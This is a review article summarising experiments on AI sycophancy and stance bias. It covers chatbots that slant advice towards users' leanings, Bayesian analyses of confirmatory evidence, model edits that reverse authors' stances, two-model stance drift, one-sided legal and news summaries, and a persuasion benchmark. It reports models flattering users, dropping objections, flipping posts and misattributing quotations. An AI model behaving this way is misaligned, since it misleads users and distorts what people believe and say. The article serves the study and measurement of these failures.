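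How the user's mood is conveyed can also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the system prompt mentioned distress, but its rate of withheld criticism rose by 16 points when users described the distress themselves earlier in the conversation.

### Slanted advice and closer choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* counts single considerations and also records what people decided after the conversation. Each of 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how much to invest in a share fund, or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chatbots had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

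Claude Sonnet 4 checked the conversations against a list of 201 considerations. Human raters agreed with it on 79% of items and with one another on 73%. The study's regression results imply the following chances that a chatbot would raise a given consideration.

| Chatbot | If it supports the user's leaning | If it opposes the user's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 39–41% | 25–27% |
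| Told to build the user's confidence | 42–48% | 15–16% |

In the article, the ordinary chatbot's bias of 29 percentage points is the sum of two changes. When a user leans towards one side, the chatbot becomes about 14 points more likely to mention each consideration for that side and about 15 points less likely to mention each consideration against it. In the average conversation, 62% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning.

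Every participant had a leaning, so there is no neutral rate against which to separate suppression of opposing considerations from amplification of supporting ones. Comparing the two chatbots partly separates them. When given the extra instruction to reassure people, the models did so more by dropping objections than by adding support. The instruction raised supporting considerations by about 5 points and cut opposing ones by about 10. The cut was also the larger change in odds, even though supporting considerations had more room to rise than opposing ones had to fall.

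The ordinary chatbot was instructed to write about two sentences per message, but this limit does not seem to explain its slant. Removing it doubled the length of the chatbot's first replies, from 40 words to 84, and the supporting share barely moved, from 64% to 62%. The researchers also sent the same opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The slant has shown no significant trend since 2024.

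Yet the advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Among participants who decided without a chat, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, and the effect did not differ significantly between moral decisions and others. The chat also reduced errors on the seven tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought the gap between the groups would widen.

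The two findings are compatible because slanted advice can still give people information they had not considered. Suppose one resident thinks a fair congestion charge would be £16, another thinks £4, and a balanced adviser would say £10. A chatbot that shifts its answer £2 towards each user's figure tells the first resident £12 and the second £8. If both move halfway towards the advice, they end up at £14 and £6. The gap shrinks from £12 to £8, even though both received biased advice and neither allowed for the bias. With a slant of £6, the chatbot would repeat each resident's own figure and neither would move, while a larger slant would push them further apart.

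The experiment roughly fits this pattern. The chatbot with the extra instruction narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Within the ordinary conversations, choices came closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more checkable facts. The share of supporting considerations predicted the result better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. These are correlations, but they suggest that the content of the chatbot's replies matters more than their tone.

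Another explanation the researchers offer is that users expect some flattery and correct for it. In their formal model, two users with different starting beliefs consult an AI that has useful information and slants it towards each user's belief. Users who know the size of the slant can subtract it, so only slant beyond what they expect affects the gap between them. In the example, residents who knew about the £2 slant would both read the advice as £10 and end up at £13 and £7.

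The evidence for this correction is weak. More slant would weaken convergence even if nobody corrected for it, as the first version of the example shows. People who use AI at least weekly did converge more than those who use it less, which supports correction, but frequent users may differ in other ways. The decisions also rarely involved political identity or personal quarrels, and the researchers accept that one-sided advice may do more harm in those cases. The result also does not contradict the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which had no group without a chatbot.

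### Confidence without progress

People can also become more certain of a decision without making a better one. On tasks without a correct answer, participants' certainty rose by 0.13 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary version and by 0.20 after a chat with the more sycophantic version. On tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic version was no better than the ordinary one at reducing errors.

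Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how selected evidence could raise a user's confidence even when the evidence is genuine and the user reasons perfectly. A user who has seen evidence *d₀* gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h|d₀)*, then tells the model one hypothesis, *h\**, chosen according to those probabilities. An unbiased model would reply with an example *d₁* drawn from the world as it is, but the sycophantic model draws one from the examples that would be typical if *h\** were true. Unaware of this, the user updates by Bayes' rule as if the example were independent evidence.

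Averaged over the hypotheses that users might state, the chance of receiving a given example is

*p(d₁|d₀) = sum over h\* of p(d₁|h\*) × p(h\*|d₀)*

This is exactly how likely the user already thought that example was. It is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when one averages over all possible examples:

*average of p(h|d₀,d₁) = p(h|d₀)*

The conversation changes individual beliefs but leaves their average the same, whatever the truth is. Suppose 100 residents all think there is a 60% chance that a congestion charge would hurt trade. Sixty tell the model it would, and 40 say it would not. The model answers each with a true story about one shop. If the resident said the charge would hurt trade, the story has an 80% chance of describing falling takings; otherwise the chance is 30%. By Bayes' rule, a resident who reads about falling takings moves to 80%, and one who reads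 about rising takings moves to 30%.

On average, the 60 residents who predicted harm go from 60% to 70%, and the other 40 go from 60% to 45%. The average over all 100 is still 60%. If they keep asking about the same hypotheses, the groups will approach certainty in opposite conclusions without learning anything about the charge.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a number game. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the later sequences under different instructions.

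| Instruction to the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instruction, the chatbot made people more confident, but few found the rule. Random sequences led five times as many people to the rule. They also sharply reduced confidence, which was appropriate because most guesses were wrong. In the three instructed conditions, the sequences obeyed the true rule, so the harm came from how they were selected, not from false information.

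Some of the comparisons are weaker. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between sequences that fitted the guess and those that contradicted it. Batista and Griffiths call the uninstructed chatbot equivalent to the one told to confirm guesses, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either group's discovery rate. In the random group, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

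Unlike the decision experiment, the formal account assumes that the sycophantic model provides only evidence that reflects the user's hypothesis, and that the user has no idea the evidence is selected. The chatbots in the decision experiment still raised opposing considerations and useful facts. A supporter of the congestion charge who receives no objections and believes the reply is impartial is in a situation like the number game. Her situation is closer to the decision experiment if the reply omits a quarter of the usual objections and she expects some flattery.

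### Debates that last several turns

Longer conversations give users more chances to change the model's position. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people and assigned each one of 50 contested topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, the model also had a profile of the participant and their earlier answers. A control group read a single opposing statement.

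The models changed their positions more than the people did. On a five-point scale, participants in the ordinary debates changed their opinions by an average of 0.87 points, hardly more than the 0.75 points in the control group, while the model changed its position by 1.19 points. When the model had the participant's profile, the averages were 0.93 points for people and 1.48 for the model. In the ordinary debates, the distance between the two sides halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71.

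This is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because the model began with an assigned position near one end of the scale and so had more room to move towards the participant than away. It may also have drifted back to the view it would give without instructions. A debate with someone who stated no view would have shown how much of the movement depended on the participant's stance. The effect of the profile is also uncertain, since the difference between 1.19 and 1.48 is only about 1.7 standard errors.

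The model changed its position after 40% of messages containing a personal story, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 41% of those with a logical argument. These rates are similar, though the researchers conclude that personal stories were especially likely to change the model's position. They did not assess whether the arguments were good, so some of the changes may have been reasonable.

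## Summaries and rewrites of opinionated text

When a model answers a question from its own knowledge, researchers have to build the reference set from other replies, which vary between runs. Summaries and rewrites allow a stricter test because the source text contains the opinions that the output should include. Suppose both residents ask for a summary of the same public meeting, where speakers made three points for the congestion charge and three against. Any of these six points missing from the supporter's summary is an omission, and any point in it that no speaker made is an addition.

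A rewrite that only improves the wording should keep every opinion at its original strength. A summary has to leave something out, so its omissions are evidence of bias only if it cuts more from one side than the other, or if the side it cuts more from depends on the reader. Few studies have varied the reader. Most vary the author's stance or the mix of sources, so they measure distortions that any reader would encounter.

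### Edited posts and essays

When users ask a model to polish a post they wrote, the post reveals their stance. An experiment with posts from both sides is therefore close to a dual-stance test. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues gave nine models short texts by people on both sides of 13 contested topics. The models either improved a tweet or turned a one-sentence argument into a post, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

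Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of texts on each side. The bias of a rewrite is its score minus the score of the original. The researchers then fitted a regression for each model and topic:

*bias = average bias + effect of the author's side + effect of the particular text + effect of the prompt wording + error*

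The average bias measures the overall direction in which a model shifts authors' expressed opinions. On the tweets, Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on atheism. Most of the other models behaved similarly. The average bias would not detect flattery, because a model that strengthened every author's own view by the same amount would have an average bias of zero.

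Tsirtsis and colleagues leave rewrites that reversed the author's stance out of the regression, because an author would be unlikely to post them. They report these reversals separately, and the reversal rates differ greatly between the two groups of authors.

| Topic and task | Gemma 3 12B, "for" authors | Gemma 3 12B, "against" authors | GPT-5.6 Luna, "for" authors | GPT-5.6 Luna, "against" authors |
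|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, improved post | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Abortion, improved post | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Atheism, improved post | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control, post from an argument | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty, post from an argument | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested, flipped fewer posts than Gemma, but when it rewrote posts by authors who opposed feminism, the classifiers still labeled almost one in five as supporting feminism. Excluding flipped posts removes most of Gemma's rewrites for those authors. The researchers found that including the flipped posts did not change the overall pattern.

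Some of the flips may be classification errors. The classifiers labelled only 82% of the human posts about feminism correctly, and a cheerful, polished text may resemble the "in favour" posts whatever it argues. But other flips are unmistakable. One sarcastic tweet called cracking ice alarming and ended with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B took the alarm literally and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction. Llama 3.1 8B's version of a post that called abortion murder had the hashtag #ProChoice. Gemma's bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the researchers' instructions gave it increasingly conservative viewpoints.

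The models' own opinions explain part of the bias in their edits. When the researchers asked five of the models for a statement on each topic, the opinions expressed correlated moderately with this bias (0.41), accounting for about 17% of the variation. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits were unfavourable. Asking a model for its views is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

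### From one post to many

A small lean can grow if many people on a network use the same editing tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues extend a standard model of opinion dynamics in which each person repeatedly averages their initial opinion with the opinions their contacts express. Let *λ* be the weight a person gives to their initial opinion. The tool keeps a share *m* of each expressed opinion and replaces the rest with its own neutral point. If everyone uses the tool, all are equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, then

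*long-run shift in average opinion = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]*

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the long-run shift is about 1.6 times the one-off bias. The shift grows because people move towards the edited posts they read, and the tool then edits the posts they write from their new position. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, with 60% of users relying on Gemma for posts about abortion, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that adopters always use the tool and never correct its edits. The researchers did not observe any change in real users' opinions.

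One study examined a real feature, the "Explain this post" button on X, which asks Grok for background on another user's post. The researchers sent 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts to Grok 4.1 Fast with X's published instructions. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The difference in support was 24 percentage points after allowing for repeated claims about the same post.

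Most of this difference came from one line in X's instructions that encouraged Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that line, neither the difference in support nor that in opposition was statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, but the result shows that an apparently general instruction can favour one side. The experiment varied the author's stance but not the reader's, so pro-choice and pro-life readers of the same post would have got the same treatment.

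### Essays that become neutral

Models can also move a text towards the middle. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini and did not manipulate anyone's stance. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Among people who had the model generate much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without access.

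This is a relative increase, so it would turn a share of 30% into 51%, or 10% into 17%. It is also weaker evidence than a randomised result, because participants chose how much to use the model. About half of those with access used it little or not at all, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The study compared groups of writers, so it cannot show that the model removed any particular writer's opinion. Heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

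A second experiment has a firmer baseline. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the students' own revisions with edits by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which were given the same expert feedback. The models' edits changed more of the vocabulary than the students' revisions did and moved the essays in a common direction, which the researchers interpret as support for self-driving cars. They base this interpretation on embeddings and selected examples, and did not count how many arguments on each side remained after editing.

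The examples show the kinds of changes such a count could include. One student listed four objections before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5-mini kept the benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. Another student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the student's conclusion, which no longer followed.

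Readers can also see AI-assisted writers as more extreme. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), about 10,000 readers rated paragraphs that 1,501 writers had produced with and without AI help. On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident when they had used AI. These distortions were largest when the writer gave the model only a number for their stance.

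The writers' approval is a weak safeguard, because they routinely accepted the AI-assisted paragraphs as reflecting their views and preferred them to their own writing. Their views may also have moved towards the text as they worked with the model, so they may have checked the draft against a slightly different opinion from the one they started with. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite an early experiment on this kind of shift, *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by Jakesch and colleagues (2023).

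### Passing a stance through two models

Often one person uses a model to write a message and another uses a model to find out what it says. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested this chain on 112 debate propositions. They told a model to write an argument of up to 100 words from one of five positions, ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A separate call to the same model read the argument and chose one of the five positions. The experiment varied the assigned position and did not tell the writing model who would read the argument.

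The researchers repeated the process 100 times for each proposition and starting position, and recorded the results in a five-by-five transition matrix. Each row is a starting position, each column is the position extracted at the end, and each cell is the probability of that outcome. If the position never changed, every cell on the diagonal would be 1. The labels below explain what each cell means.

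| Stance given | Read as agree strongly | Read as agree | Read as neutral | Read as disagree | Read as disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | Preserved | Moderated | Neutralised | Flipped | Flipped |
| Agree | Polarised | Preserved | Neutralised | Flipped | Flipped |
| Neutral | Took a side | Took a side | Preserved | Took a side | Took a side |
| Disagree | Flipped | Flipped | Neutralised | Preserved | Polarised |
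| Disagree strongly | Flipped | Flipped | Neutralised | Moderated | Preserved |

The stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal cells over all propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2. With the standard prompts, the nine models' scores ranged from 0.438 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.686 for GPT-4.1. Models with similar averages could fail on very different positions.

| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average |
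|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.996 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 | 0.982 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.168 | 0.903 | 0.686 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.857 | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.515 | 0.673 |

GPT-5.4 preserved strong positions almost perfectly but moderate ones only about one time in seven. It turned 82% of moderate positions into the strong position on the same side. GPT-4.1 preserved mild agreement much better than mild disagreement, so it would be more likely to make someone with reservations about a proposal seem firmly opposed than to make a mild supporter seem firmly in favor.

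The rate is much higher if a message only has to stay for, against or neutral. By that measure, GPT-5.4 preserved 92% of messages and GPT-4.1 preserved 95%. GPT-3.5-turbo still preserved only 68%, because it often reversed positions or turned neutral messages into opinions. Most of the errors in the newer GPT models therefore changed only the strength of a position. Some of these errors may come from the task, since a short argument has little room for the doubts that distinguish "agree" from "agree strongly". But difficulty in judging strength should produce errors in both directions, and all nine models strengthened positions more often than they weakened them.

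Nine human readers helped to show whether errors came from the writing or the reading of arguments on one proposition, that people should abandon the use of AI. They labelled 100 arguments by GPT-5.4, 20 for each of five starting positions. By majority vote, they read all 20 of the mildly supportive arguments as mild disagreement, so those errors came from the writing. They recognised mild disagreement in the arguments written from that position, but GPT-5.4 usually read them as strong disagreement, which was a reading error. Such reading errors could also affect any study that uses a model to score the strength of opinions.

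Individual readers agreed with the majority label 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. This gap somewhat overstates the human advantage because each reader's own vote counted toward the majority.

Simple remedies had little effect. GPT-4o-mini's rate did not rise by more than 0.02 when it was given worked examples or shuffled answer options, or when it was asked to state the position before choosing its letter or to check the result. Asking GPT-5.4 to check and revise raised its rate from 0.593 to 0.613, and phrasing the check as that of an impartial outsider raised it to 0.637. Adding medium reasoning effort raised it to 0.775.

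The last step, reasoning, reduced the preservation of neutral positions from 0.721 to 0.607. The two earlier changes had replaced some exaggeration with a worse error. They raised the share of mild agreement that ended as disagreement from 0.076 to 0.252, and reasoning then cut it to 0.010. The average improved at each step, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed both problems.

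### Legal summaries for one party

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) is the closest test of how models summarise text for a user with a stance. The study varied the user's role and kept the source the same. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. For each ruling, the models wrote summaries for a judge, a lawyer on each side and a reader with no stated role.

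Model judges extracted the facts and the court's reasoning from each ruling, labelled every item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked whether it appeared in the summary. The favourability score is the share of favourable items that the summary included minus the share of unfavourable items that it included. Subtracting the score of the summary for one side's lawyer from the score of the summary for the other's removes any lean the two share. The table gives these differences in percentage points, first for GPT-4o and then for a DeepSeek model.

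| Summaries compared | Facts | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer minus prosecutor | 1.1 and 2.2 | 6.8 and 6.9 |
| Plaintiff's lawyer minus respondent's lawyer | 1.6 and 2.5 | 0.6 and −2.4 |

The differences are small, and the larger ones come from the less fair comparison, between the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The prosecutor's prompt specified both incriminating and exonerating facts, as Swiss law requires, while the defence lawyer's prompt specified arguments that supported the client. The private law part is a true dual-stance test because both lawyers had the same instructions with the parties reversed. In that test, each lawyer's summary favoured the client by only about two points on facts, and not consistently on reasoning. Summaries with no stated role sometimes leaned further towards a party than the summaries for that party's lawyer.

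Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged that all of the summaries o1 wrote for the defence lawyer favoured the defence, but fewer than 20% of those it wrote for the prosecutor did. The annotators' agreement was moderate for criminal cases and only fair for private ones, but uncertainty about individual summaries can hardly explain a gap of that size.

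The mismatch may arise because the defence and private lawyers' models were prompted to anticipate and refute counterarguments. An unfavourable fact still counts as included if the summary mentions it and then rebuts it, much as the reply to the supporter of the congestion charge mentioned the objection about shops but dismissed it.

The lawyers' prompts asked for advocacy, so a one-sided summary was partly what the user wanted. Cho and colleagues are more concerned about models that infer a lawyer's role from earlier conversations and tailor a summary without being asked, but their experiment does not test that case. A fair test would give the model only the user's stance and ask for an ordinary summary of the ruling.

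### Many sources in one text

Most summarisation studies leave out the reader and either vary the sources or hold them fixed. Lai and colleagues held them fixed at one article each from the left, centre and right, and also compared models of different sizes. Larger models reproduced more slanted facts, which are facts that appear in only one of the three articles and could sway a reader if selected. The share of slanted facts reproduced rose by 8 percentage points for left-leaning articles, 6 for right-leaning ones and 13 for centrist ones between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the increases were 5, 8 and 3 points, in the same order.

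Each of these rates has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the agreement between all six comparisons is stronger evidence than any one of them. Coverage of the remaining facts barely changed. Qwen2.5-72B reproduced 54% to 66% of the slanted facts and 37% of the others. The two pools were built slightly differently, but the gap suggests that slanted facts do not disappear when a model condenses several accounts. Several newer models reproduced facts from centrist articles most often, whereas the older ones had tended to favour right-leaning articles over centrist ones.

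A summary of a single news article can be less slanted than the original. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found this for the AI summarisers built into web browsers by comparing articles of different political leanings with their summaries. The tools, especially Microsoft Edge, removed much more of the slant from articles favourable to Republicans than from other articles. Someone who reads many of these summaries will therefore lose more of one side's case than of the other's, even though each summary may look neutral.

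Models that write news from quoted opinions can misstate who holds which view. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write 10,850 articles on 31 political topics. Each article drew on ten short interview statements with invented names attached, and the mix ranged from one left-leaning and nine right-leaning statements to the reverse. The instructions prohibited distorting the quotations, but 33% to 38% of the quotations in the articles gave the speaker the opposite political position.

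A model would presumably produce such a flip if it attributed one speaker's words to another, even without changing the words. That is still a serious error for a reader who wants to know what people think, but it isn't necessarily a political one. The direction of the flips helps to distinguish speaker mix-ups from political bias. For GPT-4o, 52% of flips went from right to left, which is close to what random mix-ups would produce. For a DeepSeek-R1 model, 67% did, which suggests a political lean as well.

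When the ten statements were evenly split, only about 11% of the articles were neutral on average. This is weak evidence about the models' ability to summarise fairly, because the prompt described a journalist who had no duty of neutrality and could take any position. The flipped quotations are stronger evidence, since the prompt explicitly forbade them. GPT-4o labelled the articles, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human raters, but this comparison covered only articles by one model about one topic. All seven models are now old, the newest dating from early 2025.

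Summaries can also underrepresent opinions that few people hold. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised US participants' opinions on public questions. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. A specially trained judge then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On an open-ended question about how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

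The researchers also identified minority opinions by how much their content differed from other responses. The average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, compared with at most 0.002 for randomly chosen groups. Fewer than 10% of the minority opinions identified by either method were identified by both, so people who think few others share their view often say much the same as everyone else.

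A lower score for a rare opinion can be fair, because a summary should give more room to a concern that 400 people raised than to one that three people raised. The judge may also have difficulty scoring rare opinions, since people who felt they were in the minority often expressed uncertainty. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). A stronger test would compare equally common opinions on opposite sides of an issue.

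### Extremes, neutrality and one side

These results show three distortions, and a single average can hide two of them. The scores below are invented, but they use the scale from the experiment on social media posts, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). One author starts at 0.7 and the other at 0.3.

| What the model does | "For" post | "Against" post | Average shift | Change in the distance between them |
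|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes to extremes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Pulls to neutral | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Favours one side | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |

The average shift detects only a preference for one side. The distance between the two posts shows which of the other two patterns, if either, is present. Models can combine all three, as when an editing tool strengthens posts in favour of feminism and turns opposing posts into mild support.

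How much material a model is given may affect which pattern appears. Models exaggerated most clearly when they wrote from little more than a position on a scale, which indicates the side to argue but not the author's doubts. Neutral texts were more common when people let a model write much of an essay on an open question, and when browsers condensed slanted articles. Edits of complete posts mainly favoured one side. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this as a rule, but an experimenter could test it by giving the same model a bare stance, a list of reasons and a finished draft from the same author.

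When an author asks a model to rewrite their text, pushing it to extremes amplifies the author's opinions, and pulling it to neutral suppresses them. Favouring one side amplifies the opinions of half the authors and suppresses those of the other half, so testing only authors on the favoured side could make this bias look like sycophancy. When a reader asks for a summary of someone else's text, all three distortions can occur before the model knows anything about the reader.

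## The model's own leaning and the user's stance

A model is most likely to agree with the user, whichever side the user takes, when it has no leaning of its own. On many other questions, it agrees with only one side. In Buchan's test of Llama-3-8B, the model agreed in 100% of trials when the user said that cats are better pets than dogs, and in 95% when the user said the reverse. It agreed every time the user said that remote work is better than office work, but only 10% of the time when the user said the opposite.

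Testing only the first claim in each pair would make both results look like sycophancy, the same mistake as with the model's preference for books over films. If the test included only supporters of office work, the model would wrongly look independent because it rejects their view nine times out of ten.

The model agreed with both sides on seven topics. On 14 others, such as remote work, its agreement rates for the two sides were more than 40 points apart. These 14 include the shape of the Earth (0% for flat, 100% for round) and whether modern abstract art is real art (75% for yes, 20% for no). Agreement rates alone cannot show which of these leanings has evidence behind it. The model also doesn't always defer to the user when it lacks a clear leaning. It usually rejected both the claim that carrots improve eyesight (5% agreement) and the claim that they don't (20%).

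The model's agreement also depended on the prompt, which cast it as a friend. On three of the topics where the model had agreed with everyone, including cats and dogs, a neutral prompt cut agreement from 93% to 5%, so having no leaning was not enough to make it defer to the user.

### Yielding to one side

Political questions produce a more lopsided pattern. *Templated or fully synthetic?* covers six contested topics and varies both the user's stance and the task. Three model judges rated each reply from GPT-5.4 mini on a five-point scale between the two sides, from −2 to 2. The table shows the average lean for requests for information. Positive numbers are leans towards the side named in the second column, and negative numbers towards the other side.

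| Topic | Side | User states no view | User is on this side | User is on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Ukraine | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Immigration | More open | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Climate change | Urgent action | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Israel–Palestine | Palestinians | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| US and Israeli strikes on Iran | Iran | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| AI adoption | Sceptical | About 0 | 0.56 | −1.00 |

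Users who wrote from a pro-Ukrainian standpoint received replies that leaned strongly towards Ukraine, while those who wrote from a pro-Russian standpoint received almost the same replies as users who expressed no stance. Immigration followed the same pattern, as did the two Middle Eastern conflicts, though more weakly. On AI adoption, the model moved clearly towards users on both sides. The study concludes that, apart from AI adoption, the model shifts towards users' views only when those views match its own overall lean.

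Climate change fits that description less well. Replies to users without a stance leaned 0.39 towards urgent action, while replies to users who favoured a slower transition were close to the midpoint, a shift of 0.37 points towards those users' view. Replies to supporters of urgent action shifted about as far the other way. When users shared or asked for opinions instead of information, the shifts were 0.16 towards a slower transition and 0.74 towards urgent action, which is closer to the one-sided pattern.

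Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the synthetic prompts behind these figures, using real chat messages as examples. The study also built prompts with an older method, inserting fixed phrases into templates such as "What is your opinion on X?". Some phrases meant for users without a stance implied one. In requests for information, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" produced a lean of 0.79 towards Ukraine, compared with 0.06 for the synthetic prompts. Across all topics and tasks, replies to users without a stance averaged 0.48 points from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with synthetic prompts.

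The choice of prompts can change which users a model seems to favour. Requests for information about AI adoption produced a lean of 1.29 for sceptics and 0.28 for enthusiasts with templated prompts, but 0.56 and 1.00 with synthetic ones. Both templated phrases mentioned whether AI policy was adequate, and the model may have treated the question as a sign of doubt.

Human readers found the synthetic prompts about as realistic as genuine ones and more realistic than the templates, so the synthetic results are probably the better guide to what users encounter. But no human checked the judges' ratings of the replies. Prompt construction had the same effect on Grok 4.3, but Grok accommodated pro-Israeli users more than GPT-5.4 mini did and pro-Palestinian users less, so the side one model favours can't be inferred from another model's results.

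### Requests for a one-sided text

Explicitly asking for one side of an issue reduces the effect of a model's own leaning but doesn't remove it. When users asked GPT-5.4 mini to write something in favour of urgent climate action, the text leaned 1.98 points that way, almost the maximum. When they asked for the other side, the text leaned only 1.00 point toward that side. On immigration, the figures were 1.82 for openness and 0.85 for restriction.

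A much larger test, *IssueBench* by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), found a similar imbalance in eight models from 2024. The researchers took writing requests and 212 political issues from real conversations and combined them. They worded each issue in three ways, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This varied the stance of the requested text, which may not be the user's own.

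The models mostly wrote what the prompt asked for. GPT-4o-mini, the most compliant, consistently wrote favourable texts on 167 issues when asked to and critical texts on 197. But on 77 of the 167 and 86 of the 197, it usually added a brief mention of the other side. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue when the prompt took no side, the less often it wrote purely critical ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

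Some of this hedging may come from the templates. *Templated or fully synthetic?* points out that one of them asks for a reply to an article about the issue without saying what the reply should argue. The models are also old. The six newer models that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued either side at close to full strength, but the prompt explicitly asked for the best good-faith argument. GPT-5.4 mini's weaker texts against urgent climate action suggest that the imbalance persists in ordinary writing requests.

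### Users who argue their case

Most of the users described so far make only one request. In LLM-bias-bench, the benchmark from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, a language model plays a user who talks with the tested model for five turns. The benchmark has 38 claims, all in Brazilian Portuguese, and three users for each claim: one who agrees, one who disagrees and one who is undecided. In half the conversations, the user asks for the tested model's opinion and presses for an answer. In the other half, the user never asks for an opinion, and the users who agree or disagree argue for their side.

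A judge model reads each conversation and labels the tested model's final reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, neutral or refusing. The three labels for a claim then determine which of nine classes the tested model falls into.

| Class | Final replies to the three users |
|---|---|
| Agree | All agree with the claim |
| Leaning agree | Two agree, one is neutral or a refusal |
| Disagree | All disagree with the claim |
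| Leaning disagree | Two disagree, one is neutral or a refusal |
| Neutral | All are neutral |
| Refusal | All are refusals |
| Sycophant | Agrees for the supporter, disagrees for the opponent |
| Contrarian | Disagrees for the supporter, agrees for the opponent |
| Inconsistent | Any other combination |

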